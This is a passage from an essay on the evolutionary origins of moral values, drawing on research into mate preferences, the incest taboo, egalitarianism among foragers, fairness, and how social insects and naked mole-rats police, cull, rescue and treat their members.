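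Octopuses have chemical machinery that could support more sociable behaviour. They have two chemical relatives of oxytocin, and like humans they use serotonin. In 2018, Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave MDMA (ecstasy) to a handful of California two-spot octopuses. The animals normally kept away from a male confined under a basket, but after the drug they spent more time near him and touched the basket with more of their arms. The sample was tiny, and approaching another animal is very different from caring about it. Still, the experiment suggests that octopuses may have a capacity for sociable behaviour that they usually suppress outside the mating season. If so, a lineage of octopuses that began to live in groups would not have to evolve sociable behaviour from scratch.

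Suppose no such change occurred, and a thinking species descended from animals that lived alone and never met their parents. According to the parental-care hypothesis, its members would not feel drawn to respond to a helpless creature's cry, or feel the distress that makes a mammal search for a missing one. They would never have been comforted, which in mice seems to be part of how the habit of comforting others spreads. They might not have favourites either, since nobody would have been reliably around when they were young.

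They could still be good at understanding others, since a hunter benefits from knowing what its prey can see, and a mate that may be dangerous is worth watching closely. In Churchland's terms, they might read minds, solve social problems and learn customs, but have very little of the caring that these abilities serve in humans. They could make agreements and keep them for as long as both sides gained. Such agreements protect anyone who has something to offer or can retaliate, but not hatchlings or the dying.

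An animal with no wish to comfort others isn't necessarily cruel. It may also have no wish to dominate or humiliate them, and might leave strangers alone. Nor would generous behavior prove that it had come to care about others. Day octopuses hunt with groups of reef fish, and the partners help one another find prey, but divers have filmed the octopuses punching fish out of the way. An observer who saw only the shared hunting could easily mistake it for friendship. To find out whether a thinking octopus cared how its partner's life went, researchers would have to test, as Batson did with his students, whether it still helped when it would lose nothing by leaving.

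## Human and primate evidence on mating, rank and fairness

Besides nursing their young, human ancestors reproduced sexually and lived in ranked groups. If sexual reproduction and rank shaped human values, their effects should appear in very different cultures and match the particular way humans mate and compete. Psychologists have tested this for mating largely by asking people what they want in a mate. Anthropologists test it for rank by comparing human societies with those of chimpanzees and bonobos, humans' closest living relatives.

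### What people want in a mate

Buss and Schmitt (2018), in *Mate Preferences and Their Behavioral Manifestations*, start from the minimum each parent must invest in a child. A woman must carry a pregnancy for nine months, while a man need only have sex once. They argue that selection therefore favoured women who chose men able and willing to provide for a family, and men who chose women with many fertile years ahead, which youth and good looks suggest. Both sexes needed a partner who would stay and be a good parent, so their preferences for these traits should be similar.

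*Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989), by the psychologist David Buss, used data from 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Women rated good financial prospects as more important than men did in 36 of the 37 samples, and men rated good looks as more important than women did in 34.

Most later papers on the question reanalysed Buss's data, but Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020) collected new data for *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*. They asked 14,399 people to describe their ideal long-term partner on scales from 1 to 7. The last column gives the difference between the sexes in standard deviations.

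| Trait of ideal partner | Women's average | Men's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 | 0.12 |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 | 0.09 |
| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 | 0.12 |
| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 | 0.27 |
| Financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 | 0.30 |

These differences are real but modest. With a difference of 0.30, if one woman and one man were chosen at random, the woman would want the richer partner only about 58% of the time. Both sexes asked for more kindness than money or beauty. The largest difference (0.96) was in the age of people's actual partners. On average, women had partners 2.4 years older than themselves, and men had partners 2.3 years younger.

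The psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood proposed another explanation in 1999. Where men hold most of the money, a woman who wants a comfortable life has reason to look for a rich husband, whatever her ancestors preferred. If this is right, the sexes should differ less in their preferences in countries where they are more equal, and Eagly and Wood found some signs of this in Buss's data. In the new data, couples were closer in age in more equal countries on every measure of equality that Walter and colleagues tried. But the sex difference in preference for money was smaller in more equal countries on only one of six measures, and the difference in preference for looks was not smaller on any. Sex roles therefore seem to explain part of the age gap but not much of the variation in stated preferences. They could still explain some of what all 45 countries have in common, because men and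 women have different roles in every one.

What people say they want may also differ from what attracts them. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 traits in a partner. Participants then rated a real or potential partner on the same traits and reported how they felt about that person. Heterosexual women said they valued earning potential much more than heterosexual men did, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. Yet neither earning potential nor attractiveness predicted one sex's feelings better than the other's. Women ranked "sexy" 23rd among the traits they wanted, but it was the 5th-best predictor of their feelings. An earlier meta-analysis by Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues (2014) had also found no significant sex difference in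 how well these two traits predicted feelings. People may still use their stated preferences to decide whom to meet, which ratings of someone they already know would not reveal.

Wanting a rich husband is not a moral conviction. Chastity, meaning no sexual experience before marriage, is the trait in Buss's survey closest to a moral rule, and men valued it significantly more than women did in only 23 of the 37 samples. *International preferences in selecting mates* (1990), a further analysis of the survey, found that cultures differed more over chastity than over any other trait. So the evidence for an evolved sex difference is weakest for the preference most like a moral value.

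### Jealousy and pair bonds

Human fertilization happens inside the woman's body, so for most of history a man could not be certain that a child was his. Buss and others argue that men who guarded against raising another man's child left more descendants. A woman knew which children were hers, but she could lose a great deal if her partner began helping another family instead. On this reasoning, men should be more upset than women by sexual infidelity, and women should be more upset than men when a partner falls in love with someone else.

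Buss and his colleagues asked students to imagine a partner's sexual infidelity and emotional infidelity. According to *Love and Infidelity*, 60% of the men and 17% of the women found the sexual infidelity more distressing. *Male Sex, Masculinization, Sexual Orientation, and Gynephilia Synergistically Predict Increased Sexual Jealousy* similarly reports that, among 3,285 heterosexuals, 58.5% of men and 30.7% of women were at least as upset by the sexual side of an affair as by the emotional side. Among gay men it was 30.0%. This lower figure fits the evolutionary account, because a gay man's partner cannot deceive him about who fathered a child, but gay couples may also have different expectations about sex outside the relationship.

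The psychologist Christine Harris doubts that men and women inherited different kinds of jealousy. *The Relationship between Jealousy and Mate Retention Strategies in Romantic Relationships* summarizes her view that people become jealous when they judge that a rival threatens something important in the relationship or in how they see themselves. What counts as flirting, and therefore as a threat, depends on the culture. An influential evolutionary study had reported that a dominant rival provokes more jealousy in men than in women, and an attractive rival more in women than in men. Pollet and Saxton (2020), in *Jealousy as a Function of Rival Characteristics*, repeated the study twice and combined the available results. Only the sex difference for attractive rivals remained, and it was small.

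Jealousy also varies across cultures. *Patterns of Paternal Investment Predict Cross-Cultural Variation in Jealous Response* (Scelza, Prall and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 populations on five continents, with 1,048 participants according to *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*. People reacted more severely to infidelity where fathers invested more in their children and where extramarital sex was rarer. A man who invests little in his children loses little if one of them is another man's. The result also fits Harris's view, since people who grow up where affairs are common may learn to take them less seriously.

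The value humans place on fidelity probably depends on internal fertilization and helpful fathers, as well as on sexual reproduction. A male seahorse receives the female's eggs in his pouch and fertilizes them there, so he can be sure he is the father. Thinking descendants of seahorses would reproduce sexually, but the males would not need to guard their mates to be sure of paternity.

Attachment to a mate is harder to attribute to mammalian ancestry. In 1992, the anthropologists William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer looked for signs of romantic love in reports on 166 societies and found them in 147. But only about 9% of mammal species live in pairs, compared with roughly 90% of bird species, and neither chimpanzees nor bonobos form lasting pairs. Human pair bonds therefore probably evolved after the human line separated from theirs. When it comes to attachment to mates, we might understand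 an intelligent species descended from geese more easily than one descended from chimpanzees.

Pair bonds are relevant to individual welfare because they attach people to one particular person. The surveys cover traits, and many men may be kind, healthy and solvent. But a widow does not usually feel that another man with the same traits would make up for the husband she lost.

### Brothers and sisters

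Researchers have traced the taboo on sex between brothers and sisters further than any other sexual rule. Wilson described the avoidance behind it as an innate learning rule in his 1979 lecture, but offered no data. The sociologist Joseph Shepher had already examined 2,769 marriages of people brought up in kibbutzim and found hardly any between people reared in the same children's group. Ruse and Wilson later cited the kibbutz case.

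In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides identified two cues that people seem to use to recognize siblings. A child who sees its mother caring for a newborn tends, as an adult, to feel strong disgust at the thought of sex with that sibling and to be more willing to do that sibling favours. For younger siblings, who cannot have seen the older ones as newborns, the number of years spent in the same home predicts both the disgust and the favours. An earlier study by the same researchers found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the other sex morally condemned incest between other people more severely.

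The incest taboo is one of the best-documented cases of childhood cues producing a feeling that becomes a moral rule. It also depends on mammalian life, because one of the cues is the sight of a mother with her baby. A sexually reproducing species that scattered its eggs would need another way to avoid inbreeding, such as recognising family by smell or moving far from home, and might never develop a taboo.

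The evidence is still inconclusive. For a 2009 study, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 adults who grew up in kibbutzim. Many remembered being attracted to members of their own group, and few remembered any aversion. Shor and Simchai think the close-knit groups discouraged such relationships. Culture can also override the avoidance, or at least permit exceptions. Census returns from Roman Egypt suggest that about a sixth of marriages were between full siblings, although some historians suspect many of the husbands were adopted sons.

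### Apes, foragers and would-be rulers

Male chimpanzees compete for rank, and the top male usually depends on allies to gain and keep his position. The others can turn on him. At Fongoli in Senegal, a community drove out its former top male, Foudouko, and killed him in 2013, years after he lost his rank. Female bonobos are smaller than males, but they form coalitions against them. Martin Surbeck and colleagues reported in 2025 that females in six wild communities won about 61% of their conflicts with males, and that 85% of female coalitions targeted males. Both species still have ranks, but subordinates sometimes join forces against a stronger individual.

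Many nomadic human foragers have no one who can give orders to other adults. When a Ju/'hoan hunter in the Kalahari kills a large animal, his companions complain that it is thin and was hardly worth the walk. The insults are meant to curb his pride. One Ju/'hoan told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, and that his pride will one day make him kill somebody.

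The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who had studied wild chimpanzees and Montenegrin tribes, called this pattern reverse dominance. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he drew on reports from 48 small-scale societies to argue that people who live as equals still want to dominate others, but ordinary members act together to dominate anyone who tries to rule them. They usually begin with gossip and ridicule. If that fails, they ignore the would-be ruler's orders, move away from him or expel him, and in extreme cases they kill him. Sometimes a close relative does the killing to prevent a feud.

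Boehm thought that humans inherited three things from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees and bonobos: an urge to dominate, a dislike of being dominated, and the ability to form alliances. Hunting weapons then made a strong man much easier to kill, and language let weaker members of the group discover that they shared a grievance and agree on what to do about it. Each man might have liked to rule, but he disliked being ruled even more, so he gave up the chance to rule in return for protection from being ruled. On this account, the ideal of liberty grew out of resentment of domination, and the ideal of equality out of this bargain. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later drew on Boehm's work when he added liberty to his list of moral foundations.

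If Boehm is right, a species whose ancestors never competed for rank might live as equals without valuing equality, because no one would have threatened it. The species might also be badly prepared for the first member who tried to dominate the others. Policing one another isn't enough to make a species value equality, either. Worker bees destroy one another's eggs, but this protects the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction.

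The anthropologist James Woodburn had already offered a simpler explanation of equality among foragers in 1982. People who eat their food soon after getting it have no stores that a ruler could seize. They can walk away from a bully at any time, and every man owns weapons. Under those conditions, equality might not need a special motive. But then it would be odd for foragers to put so much effort into ridiculing the proud. Both explanations may be partly right, and ridicule may be more effective when people can easily leave.

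Foragers also vary more than Boehm suggests. Fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest had nobles and slaves without ever having farmed. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that some human groups of the last ice age probably had similar inequality. Even among people who restrain their leaders, equality often extends only to adult men, and rank still brings advantages. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 nonindustrial societies in 2016 and found that men of higher status had more reproductive success, with a correlation of about 0.19. The link was no weaker among foragers than among farmers and herders.

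Another difficulty is that people in most societies respect their superiors as well as resenting bullies. If primate rank can explain both obedience and rebellion, neither is good evidence for the explanation unless the theory predicts when each will occur. The reports that foragers restrain would-be rulers are convincing. The idea that this restraint reflects an ideal inherited from ape politics is plausible, but nobody has tested it nearly as directly as Lieberman and her colleagues tested the incest taboo.

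### Getting less and getting more

Fairness might have similar origins. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused a slice of cucumber after seeing a neighbour receive a grape for the same task. The monkeys may have been objecting to unequal rewards, or they may have seen the grapes and hoped for one. In 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues combined data from 23 such experiments, covering 18 species, and found no overall evidence that animals reject food because another animal gets more.

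Human children do reject unequal divisions. In a study published in 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and others tested 866 pairs of children in seven societies. One child in each pair could accept a proposed division of sweets or pull a handle that left both with nothing. In all seven societies, children came to refuse divisions that gave them one sweet and their partner four. Older children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also refused divisions that gave them the larger share, but those in the other four societies did not.

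An animal that resents losing rank would probably also dislike getting less than others. Refusing to get more is different, because the child gives up sweets to avoid an advantage. That part of fairness is closer to treating the other child's interests as equal to one's own, and it appears to depend more on culture.

### Rules in 60 and 256 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?*, by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), starts from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess.

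To test this, they went through more than 600,000 words describing ethics in 60 societies, drawn from over 600 sources in an archive of anthropologists' reports. They found 962 passages in which a society judged one of the seven behaviours, and in 961 the judgement was favourable. The exception was a report from Chuuk in Micronesia, which said that open theft was admired there because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region of the world. Rules about dividing disputed resources were the rarest.

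In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to the archive's other 196 societies, for a total of 256. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and had a program count those words in the passages about morality. They checked the program against the earlier hand coding, and again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. A program can cover far more text than human readers can, but counting words is a cruder method, because a passage can mention bravery without anyone approving of it.

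Both studies covered only the seven behaviours specified by the theory, so they cannot show that these are more widespread than, say, rules about sex or purity. Outsiders wrote most of the reports and may have asked about the virtues they expected to find. Knowing that people generally approve of a behaviour also doesn't tell us what they do when values conflict, for example when a man's brother has robbed his neighbour.

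None of Curry's seven rules requires anyone to care how a particular being's life goes for its own sake, and this omission is the list's most important feature for the question of alien values. Thinking bees could help their sisters, defend the hive bravely, defer to the queen and respect the boundaries of other hives, yet feel nothing for a worker who could no longer fly. A species might agree with humans on nearly all of the rules and still differ completely over individual welfare.

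### Many societies, one ancestry

Even perfect agreement among all 256 societies would be weak evidence about creatures on another planet, because everyone in them descends from the same African ancestors, who lived within roughly the last 300,000 years. These societies all have nursing mothers, long childhoods, sex and a primate's interest in rank. If any of these produced a moral rule, the rule would appear in every society, just as it would if every intelligent species had to adopt it.

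Curry and his colleagues chose their 60 societies from different cultural areas, which makes it less likely that neighbours had copied one another, but the societies all still share human ancestry. Human morality has arisen only once, so they could not compare independent origins, as Hughes and colleagues did with eight insect lineages in which eusociality had evolved separately. The 256 societies can still be used to show when human ancestry is not enough to produce a value, because such a value may differ greatly between societies, as chastity does.

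### Values that need no mother, mate or rank

Arguments about other lineages therefore have to rest on something besides human agreement, and returning favours has the best independent support. Suppose the giver of a favour loses *c*, the recipient gains *b*, and after each meeting the two have a probability *w* of meeting again. Partners who keep helping each other each gain *b* − *c* per meeting, for an average total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A cheat who takes help without returning it gains *b* once, and then the partner stops helping. Honest partners do better than the cheat when *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. If the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three.

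Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton published this result in 1981, building on work by Robert Trivers. The threshold is the same as in Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another meeting in place of relatedness. The result does not involve milk, mating or rank, but it does assume that partners can recognize a cheat and stop helping, and that enough others are already willing to reciprocate, since a lone reciprocator among cheats gains nothing.

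Exchange also occurs far from mammals. Plant roots supply soil fungi with sugar and receive phosphorus in return, and in experiments by Toby Kiers and colleagues (2011) each side sent more to the partners that gave more. This exchange presumably works without gratitude, so a thinking species that traded favours might regard honesty as a sacred duty or as ordinary prudence.

Respect for possession may be nearly as widespread. When two male speckled wood butterflies meet in a patch of sunlight, the one that was there first nearly always keeps it. But he may win only because the sun has warmed him and he flies better, so the butterflies are weaker evidence than the fungi. Loyalty to relatives and the group doesn't require nursing, mating within the group or a struggle for rank either, since colonies of sterile workers show it in extreme form.

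| Human value | Proposed source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tenderness towards one's own young | Parenting | Strong: experiments on several mammals identify the brain regions |
| Care for adults in distress | Parenting | Moderate: in mice it partly uses the same cells |
| Taboo on sibling incest | Mating | Fairly strong, though interviews and Roman Egypt raise doubts |
| Sexual fidelity | Mating | Moderate: jealousy varies with what fathers contribute |
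| Romantic love | Mating | Moderate: common in human societies, but chimpanzees and bonobos do not form lasting pairs |
| Chastity before marriage | Mating | Weak: cultures disagree widely |
| Deference to superiors | Rank | Moderate: widespread in humans, with clear parallels in apes |
| Liberty and equality | Rank | Weak to moderate: foragers restrain bullies, but the link to apes is untested |
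| Returning favours, keeping bargains | Exchange between non-relatives | Strong: theory, human societies and distant lineages agree |
| Respect for possession | Exchange between non-relatives | Moderate: other explanations fit some of the animal cases |
| Equal shares | Exchange between non-relatives, perhaps rank | Mixed: children everywhere resist getting less, but not getting more |

Concern for individual welfare has no row in the table because nobody has traced it to a single source. Parenting probably contributes most, since it makes one creature's hunger or fear a reason for another to act. Pair bonds add attachment to a partner who can't be replaced. Resistance to bullies may add the idea that a person can refuse what others demand, even when refusing inconveniences the group. Wilson's termites, who consider personal rights an evil, may lack that idea because their ancestors had no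 bullies to resist.

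## How hive species treat their members

Biologists have recorded what workers in living colonies do when a nestmate lays an egg, catches a disease or loses a leg, and the responses include both killing and surgery. These records allow a partial test of what a reader might expect of Street's imagined insects, that creatures who care above all for the community would treat single members as expendable.

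### Destroyed eggs and surplus queens

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, compared the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs in honeybee colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (counts from Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006), so a queen-laid egg was about 67 times as likely to survive that long. Workers evidently removed many of the queen's eggs too, perhaps because handling had damaged them or changed their smell.

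Few workers' sons survive this policing. Workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a hive, yet only 37 of 28,980 adult drones sampled were workers' sons. Hatching failure can't account for the loss of workers' sons in the common wasp, which also polices, although some biologists suspected that workers were only removing eggs that would never hatch. The wasp's worker-laid eggs hatch less often than the queen's (68% against 82%), but that gap is much too small to explain why no workers' sons reach adulthood.

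Policing, in which workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, is weaker evidence of indifference to individuals than it may seem. A newly laid egg has no nervous system, so it cannot suffer when it is destroyed. Policing also stops once the eggs hatch, and honeybee workers feed a larva whether its mother was the queen or another worker.

The killing of surplus queens is more troubling. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so adults cannot use food to control which larvae become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that up to 20% of the females become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year. The extra queens cannot work or found colonies alone, and workers soon kill them. In some termites, many nestmates become replacement breeders after the king and queen die, and the colony then kills all but one of each sex. These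 victims are healthy, but they are killed because the colony has no use for them. If members of their species can suffer at all, presumably they can too.

### Self-sacrifice under pressure

Hive workers also give up a great deal, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue that much of this altruism is enforced, meaning that other members block the selfish alternative. It might therefore be weaker evidence that the workers' descendants would be unusually generous. Kinship theory had already suggested that policing leaves a worker little to gain by laying eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this by comparing the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They scored policing by how much less likely a worker-laid egg was to survive than a queen-laid one, and they dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the range of results.

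| Species | Policing score | Relatedness between workers | Active ovaries, queen present | Active ovaries, queen gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 98% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 0.51 | 1% | 30% |
| European hornet | 98% | 0.68 | 3% | 12% |
| Saxon wasp | 88% | 0.62 | 12% | 12% |
| A paper wasp, *Polistes chinensis* | 41% | 0.75 | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, stricter policing was very strongly correlated with fewer egg-laying workers (−0.94), even after accounting for how closely some of the species are related. While the queen was alive, workers in colonies whose members were more closely related were more likely to lay, probably because close relatives police one another less. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, closer relatives were less likely to lay. Kinship therefore seems to promote altruism, but differences in policing outweigh its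 effect when there is a queen.

Ten species is a small sample, and a queen's death changes other things in a colony besides policing, such as the scent that affects workers' ovaries. Still, the jump among honeybees from fewer than one worker in a thousand to more than a third makes it hard to believe that the workers are simply devoted to their sisters' welfare.

Coercion starts before adulthood. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half of female honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about one in 10,000 does, because adult workers give the others too little food. Some insects evade such controls. In one stingless bee species, females raised in small worker cells sometimes become dwarf queens, which head 22% of colonies. Bumblebee workers occasionally kill their mother, which ends her policing.

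When a worker honeybee lays an egg, her nestmates destroy it and usually leave her alone. Because these eggs rarely survive, selection has reduced the number of workers that lay. A worker that doesn't lay is probably not suppressing a desire to do so out of fear. In some ants, nestmates attack the laying worker herself, which can make her ovaries shrink. A thinking descendant of honeybees might have no wish for children, or might want them only once the queen died. In neither case would her childlessness be evidence of kindness, because it would have evolved through nestmates destroying workers' eggs.

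### Killing the sick

The invasive garden ant *Lasius neglectus* responds to disease in two stages. If fungal spores land on a nestmate, workers groom them off and apply disinfectant. If the fungus gets inside a pupa, they kill the pupa. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* (Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues, 2018) reports video of workers pulling infected pupae out of their cocoons, biting holes in them and spraying them with poison that is mostly formic acid. Most of the pupae were still alive when this began, and the fungus was not yet contagious.

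The ants chose their victims fairly accurately. Of the pupae they unpacked, 85% later proved to be infected, compared with 25% of those they left in their cocoons. Groups of eight ants with five days to treat a pupa reduced the number of pupae that became contagious by 95%. In small experimental nests, a contagious corpse fatally infected 42% of the ants, but none caught an infection from a corpse that workers had already disinfected.

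Pull and colleagues describe an ant colony's response to fungal infection as a choice between care and killing, in which the colony looks after members while it can and sacrifices them when it must. Ants cannot cure a fungus that is already growing inside a body. Humans would be horrified by a hospital that killed infected patients, but hospitals have isolation wards and drugs. Killing some members to protect others does not prove indifference to them. People who care deeply about individuals have sealed a flooding compartment with sailors inside to save the rest of the ship.

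Termites are harder to defend. *Defensive behavior is linked to altered surface chemistry following infection* describes an experiment in which researchers injected termites with dead fungal cells, which could not multiply. The injection alone killed 40% of the termites, but in experimental colonies nestmates ate almost all of the injected termites within 24 hours, including many that would probably have lived. Eating a few healthy nestmates may harm a colony less than overlooking one real infection, but these termites still resemble the ones in Wilson's speech more than they resemble reluctant doctors.

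A sick pupa may also signal workers to destroy it. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) tested whether infected garden-ant pupae actively signal to workers or just smell ill. They kept infected and healthy pupae either alone or with two workers. Because ants rub their waxy surface chemicals onto one another, the researchers first fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, which let them subtract whatever the workers had left on a pupa. Two compounds increased only on infected worker pupae kept with workers. The pupae's immune genes responded to infection equally strongly with or without workers, so the smell is not just a by-product of the immune response.

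Dawson and colleagues then coated healthy pupae with extract from the signalling ones. Workers unpacked these pupae more often than pupae coated with a control extract, though the difference was barely significant for worker pupae and clearer for queen pupae.

Infected queen pupae gave no signal, but they were controlling their infections. Although they had received about ten times the workers' dose, the amount of fungus in them fell almost threefold from its peak, while in worker pupae it kept rising. So the queen pupae were not necessarily hiding their illness, even though a future queen has more to lose than a worker. It is still unknown whether a queen pupa would signal if her defences failed.

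"Altruistic" here has only its biological sense and does not imply that a pupa decides to die. The signal's timing matters for the species' possible descendants. It begins when the pupa's own defences are failing, so pupae that can recover have time to. A colony that ignored each pupa's chance of recovery would destroy far more of them.

Adult ants often leave the nest as death approaches. In 2010 Jürgen Heinze and Bartosz Walter reported that fungus-infected workers of a small European species left hours or days before they died and had no further contact with their nestmates. Workers dying of other causes also left, as did those whose lives the researchers had shortened with carbon dioxide. This suggests that the infected ants did not leave only because the fungus manipulated them, as some fungi do. A thinking descendant with this tendency might consider it shameful to die at home. She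 would then place little value on her last days, perhaps because she cared about everyone she might infect.

### Carrying home the wounded

The Matabele ant, *Megaponera analis*, eats only termites, and termite soldiers defend themselves by biting off the ants' legs or clamping on to them. For *Saving the injured* (2017), Frank, Schmitt and colleagues observed 420 raids in Ivory Coast. After a fight, the ants carry wounded nestmates home, usually about three per raid and 9 to 15 a day. To test how much this helps, the researchers made 60 of the carried ants walk home alone. Nineteen died, compared with 2 of 20 healthy ants, and spiders caused most of the deaths. Carried ants were in almost no danger on the way, and 38 of 40 marked ones joined later raids, some less than an hour after their injury.

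Some ants also treat injured nestmates inside the nest. Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair (2018), in *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant*, found that 80% of injured ants died within 24 hours if nestmates could not treat them, compared with 10% of treated ants. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society* reports that workers can distinguish infected wounds from clean ones and treat the infected ones with antimicrobial substances from a gland on the thorax, which reduces deaths among infected ants by 90%.

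Florida carpenter ants have lost that gland, and they amputate injured legs instead. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024) cut workers' legs at either the femur (the upper part) or the tibia (further down) and infected the wounds with bacteria. They returned 24 ants with femur wounds to their nestmates, which bit off the injured leg at its base in 21 cases. All 21 amputees survived, and the other three ants died.

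The carpenter ants never amputated for a tibia wound and spent longer licking it instead. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Carpenter Ants Perform Life-Saving Amputations to Treat Leg Injuries*, this care raised survival from about 15% to 75%. It also seems to be the right treatment, because ants were no more likely to live when researchers removed the leg an hour after infecting a tibia wound. This is apparently because bacteria spread faster from the lower leg. The ants take at least 40 minutes to amputate, which would be too slow.

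Ants can treat their wounded without understanding what they are doing. One carpenter ant species amputated legs with clean femur wounds about as often as legs with infected ones, and the University of Würzburg describes a second that also amputates as a precaution. Matabele ants find their wounded by smell. When researchers dabbed dead ants with two sulphur compounds that the species produces in its jaw glands, the returning column picked them up. On the way out to a raid, the ants ignored injured nestmates. Cyprus Mail's *Ants march into battle and rescue their wounded comrades* quotes the lead researcher, Erik Frank, as saying that the ants do not help "out of the goodness of their hearts". That is a sensible view of living ants, but it doesn't settle what would motivate their descendants.

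Florida carpenter ant workers also destroy eggs laid by other workers. In the experiments described in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, no more than 4% of worker-laid eggs survived the day at first. After the workers had been exposed to such eggs for nine weeks, 77% survived. Thus a species that saves its nestmates' lives also destroys their eggs, though how many it destroys depends partly on what the workers are used to.

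### When a worker is worth saving

Frank and colleagues attribute the rescues to the difficulty of replacing workers. A Matabele ant colony has roughly 900 to 2,300 members and produces about 13 new workers a day. If about a third of the 9 to 15 ants carried home each day would otherwise have died, rescue saves three to five workers a day, which is a large number compared with 13 births. The researchers estimated that rescue lets a colony grow 28.7% larger, but that figure is rough. Their model gives a gain of only 6% from rescuing ants that have lost a limb, and they scaled this up to cover every ant carried, including some with no visible injury.

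Rescue benefits a colony when the reduction in the victim's risk of death, multiplied by the value of the work she can still do, is greater than the value of the resources used to help her. Suppose carrying an ant home reduces her risk from 32% to almost nothing, and she has as much work ahead of her as a new worker. The colony gains if carrying her takes less than about a third of the resources needed to rear a replacement. For Matabele ants it takes very little, because only about 30% of the raiders carry prey on the return journey and plenty of others are free to carry the wounded.

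By the same calculation, a colony should leave behind an ant near the end of her life, because she has little work left to offer. *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help* reports that workers are less likely to rescue such an ant from an antlion, an insect larva that traps ants in sand pits. Matabele ants do not rescue nestmates that have lost five of their six legs. The badly injured ant does not respond to her helpers, so they do not pick her up. The helpers do not seem to judge these cases hopeless. Lightly injured ants, by contrast, act more injured when nestmates are near.

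Colony size matters mainly because large colonies tend to replace workers easily. An army-ant colony can rear tens of thousands of workers in a few weeks, so saving five a day would hardly change its numbers. Frank and colleagues predicted that army ants would gain less from rescue, but they did not test this. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* also treats worker value and colony size as possible explanations that need more study.

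One old observation doesn't fit the prediction very well. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* recounts how the naturalist Thomas Belt put a small stone on an army ant in Nicaragua. Its nestmates bit the stone and tugged at the ant's legs until it was free. Even a worker that is easy to replace may be worth saving if the rescue takes only a few minutes. According to *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants*, biologists have reported rescue in 25 ant species. They have named more than 14,000 species but haven't looked for rescue in most of them, so nobody knows how unusual it is.

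### A mammal that lives in a hive

Ants differ from humans both in living in hives and in being insects. Naked mole-rats help separate these differences because they are eusocial mammals.

Naked mole-rats have much in common with social insects. A typical colony has 70 or 80 members, with one queen and one to three breeding males. The other females do not ovulate while the queen is in control, and they help to dig tunnels, carry food and keep the pups warm. Colony members attack strangers of their own species and sometimes kill them. Queens may also force workers to work. In 1992 Hudson Reeve reported that queens shove workers, especially large ones and those less closely related to them, and that workers became less active when he removed the queen. However, David Jacobs and Jennifer Jarvis found no evidence of this pattern in 1996.

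In other ways naked mole-rats resemble ordinary mammals. The queen suckles her pups for about a month. Workers keep the ability to breed, and when a queen dies, several females may fight to the death to succeed her. An adult can live for more than 30 years, so its death is a far greater loss than that of an ant with only months to live. In 2010 Tinna Kalamatianos and colleagues found more oxytocin receptors in a reward region of the brain in naked mole-rats than in a solitary mole-rat species. This suggests that hive life in mammals may use some of the same mechanisms as pair bonding in voles. But voles that lack the receptor can still bond, so hormones alone are an unreliable guide.

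Mole-rat workers may acquire a mother's responses from their queen. Akiyuki Watarai and colleagues reported in 2018 that subordinate females responded more to pups' cries after eating a pregnant queen's faeces, which contain a female sex hormone. Belonging to a colony also depends partly on upbringing. Alison Barker and colleagues found in 2021 that each colony has its own dialect of chirps, and that pups moved to a foster colony learned its dialect.

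Mole-rats show that a mammal species can also have a single breeding female and hostility to strangers, so these traits do not require insect ancestry. We know less about mole-rats' concern for individual welfare, because there seems to be no published mole-rat equivalent of the trapped-rat test or the wound-care experiments on ants. If mole-rats ignored trapped companions that ordinary rats would free, hive life might weaken concern. If they looked after members too old to work, a mammal's attachments might survive even in a hive.

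### Three attitudes to a nestmate

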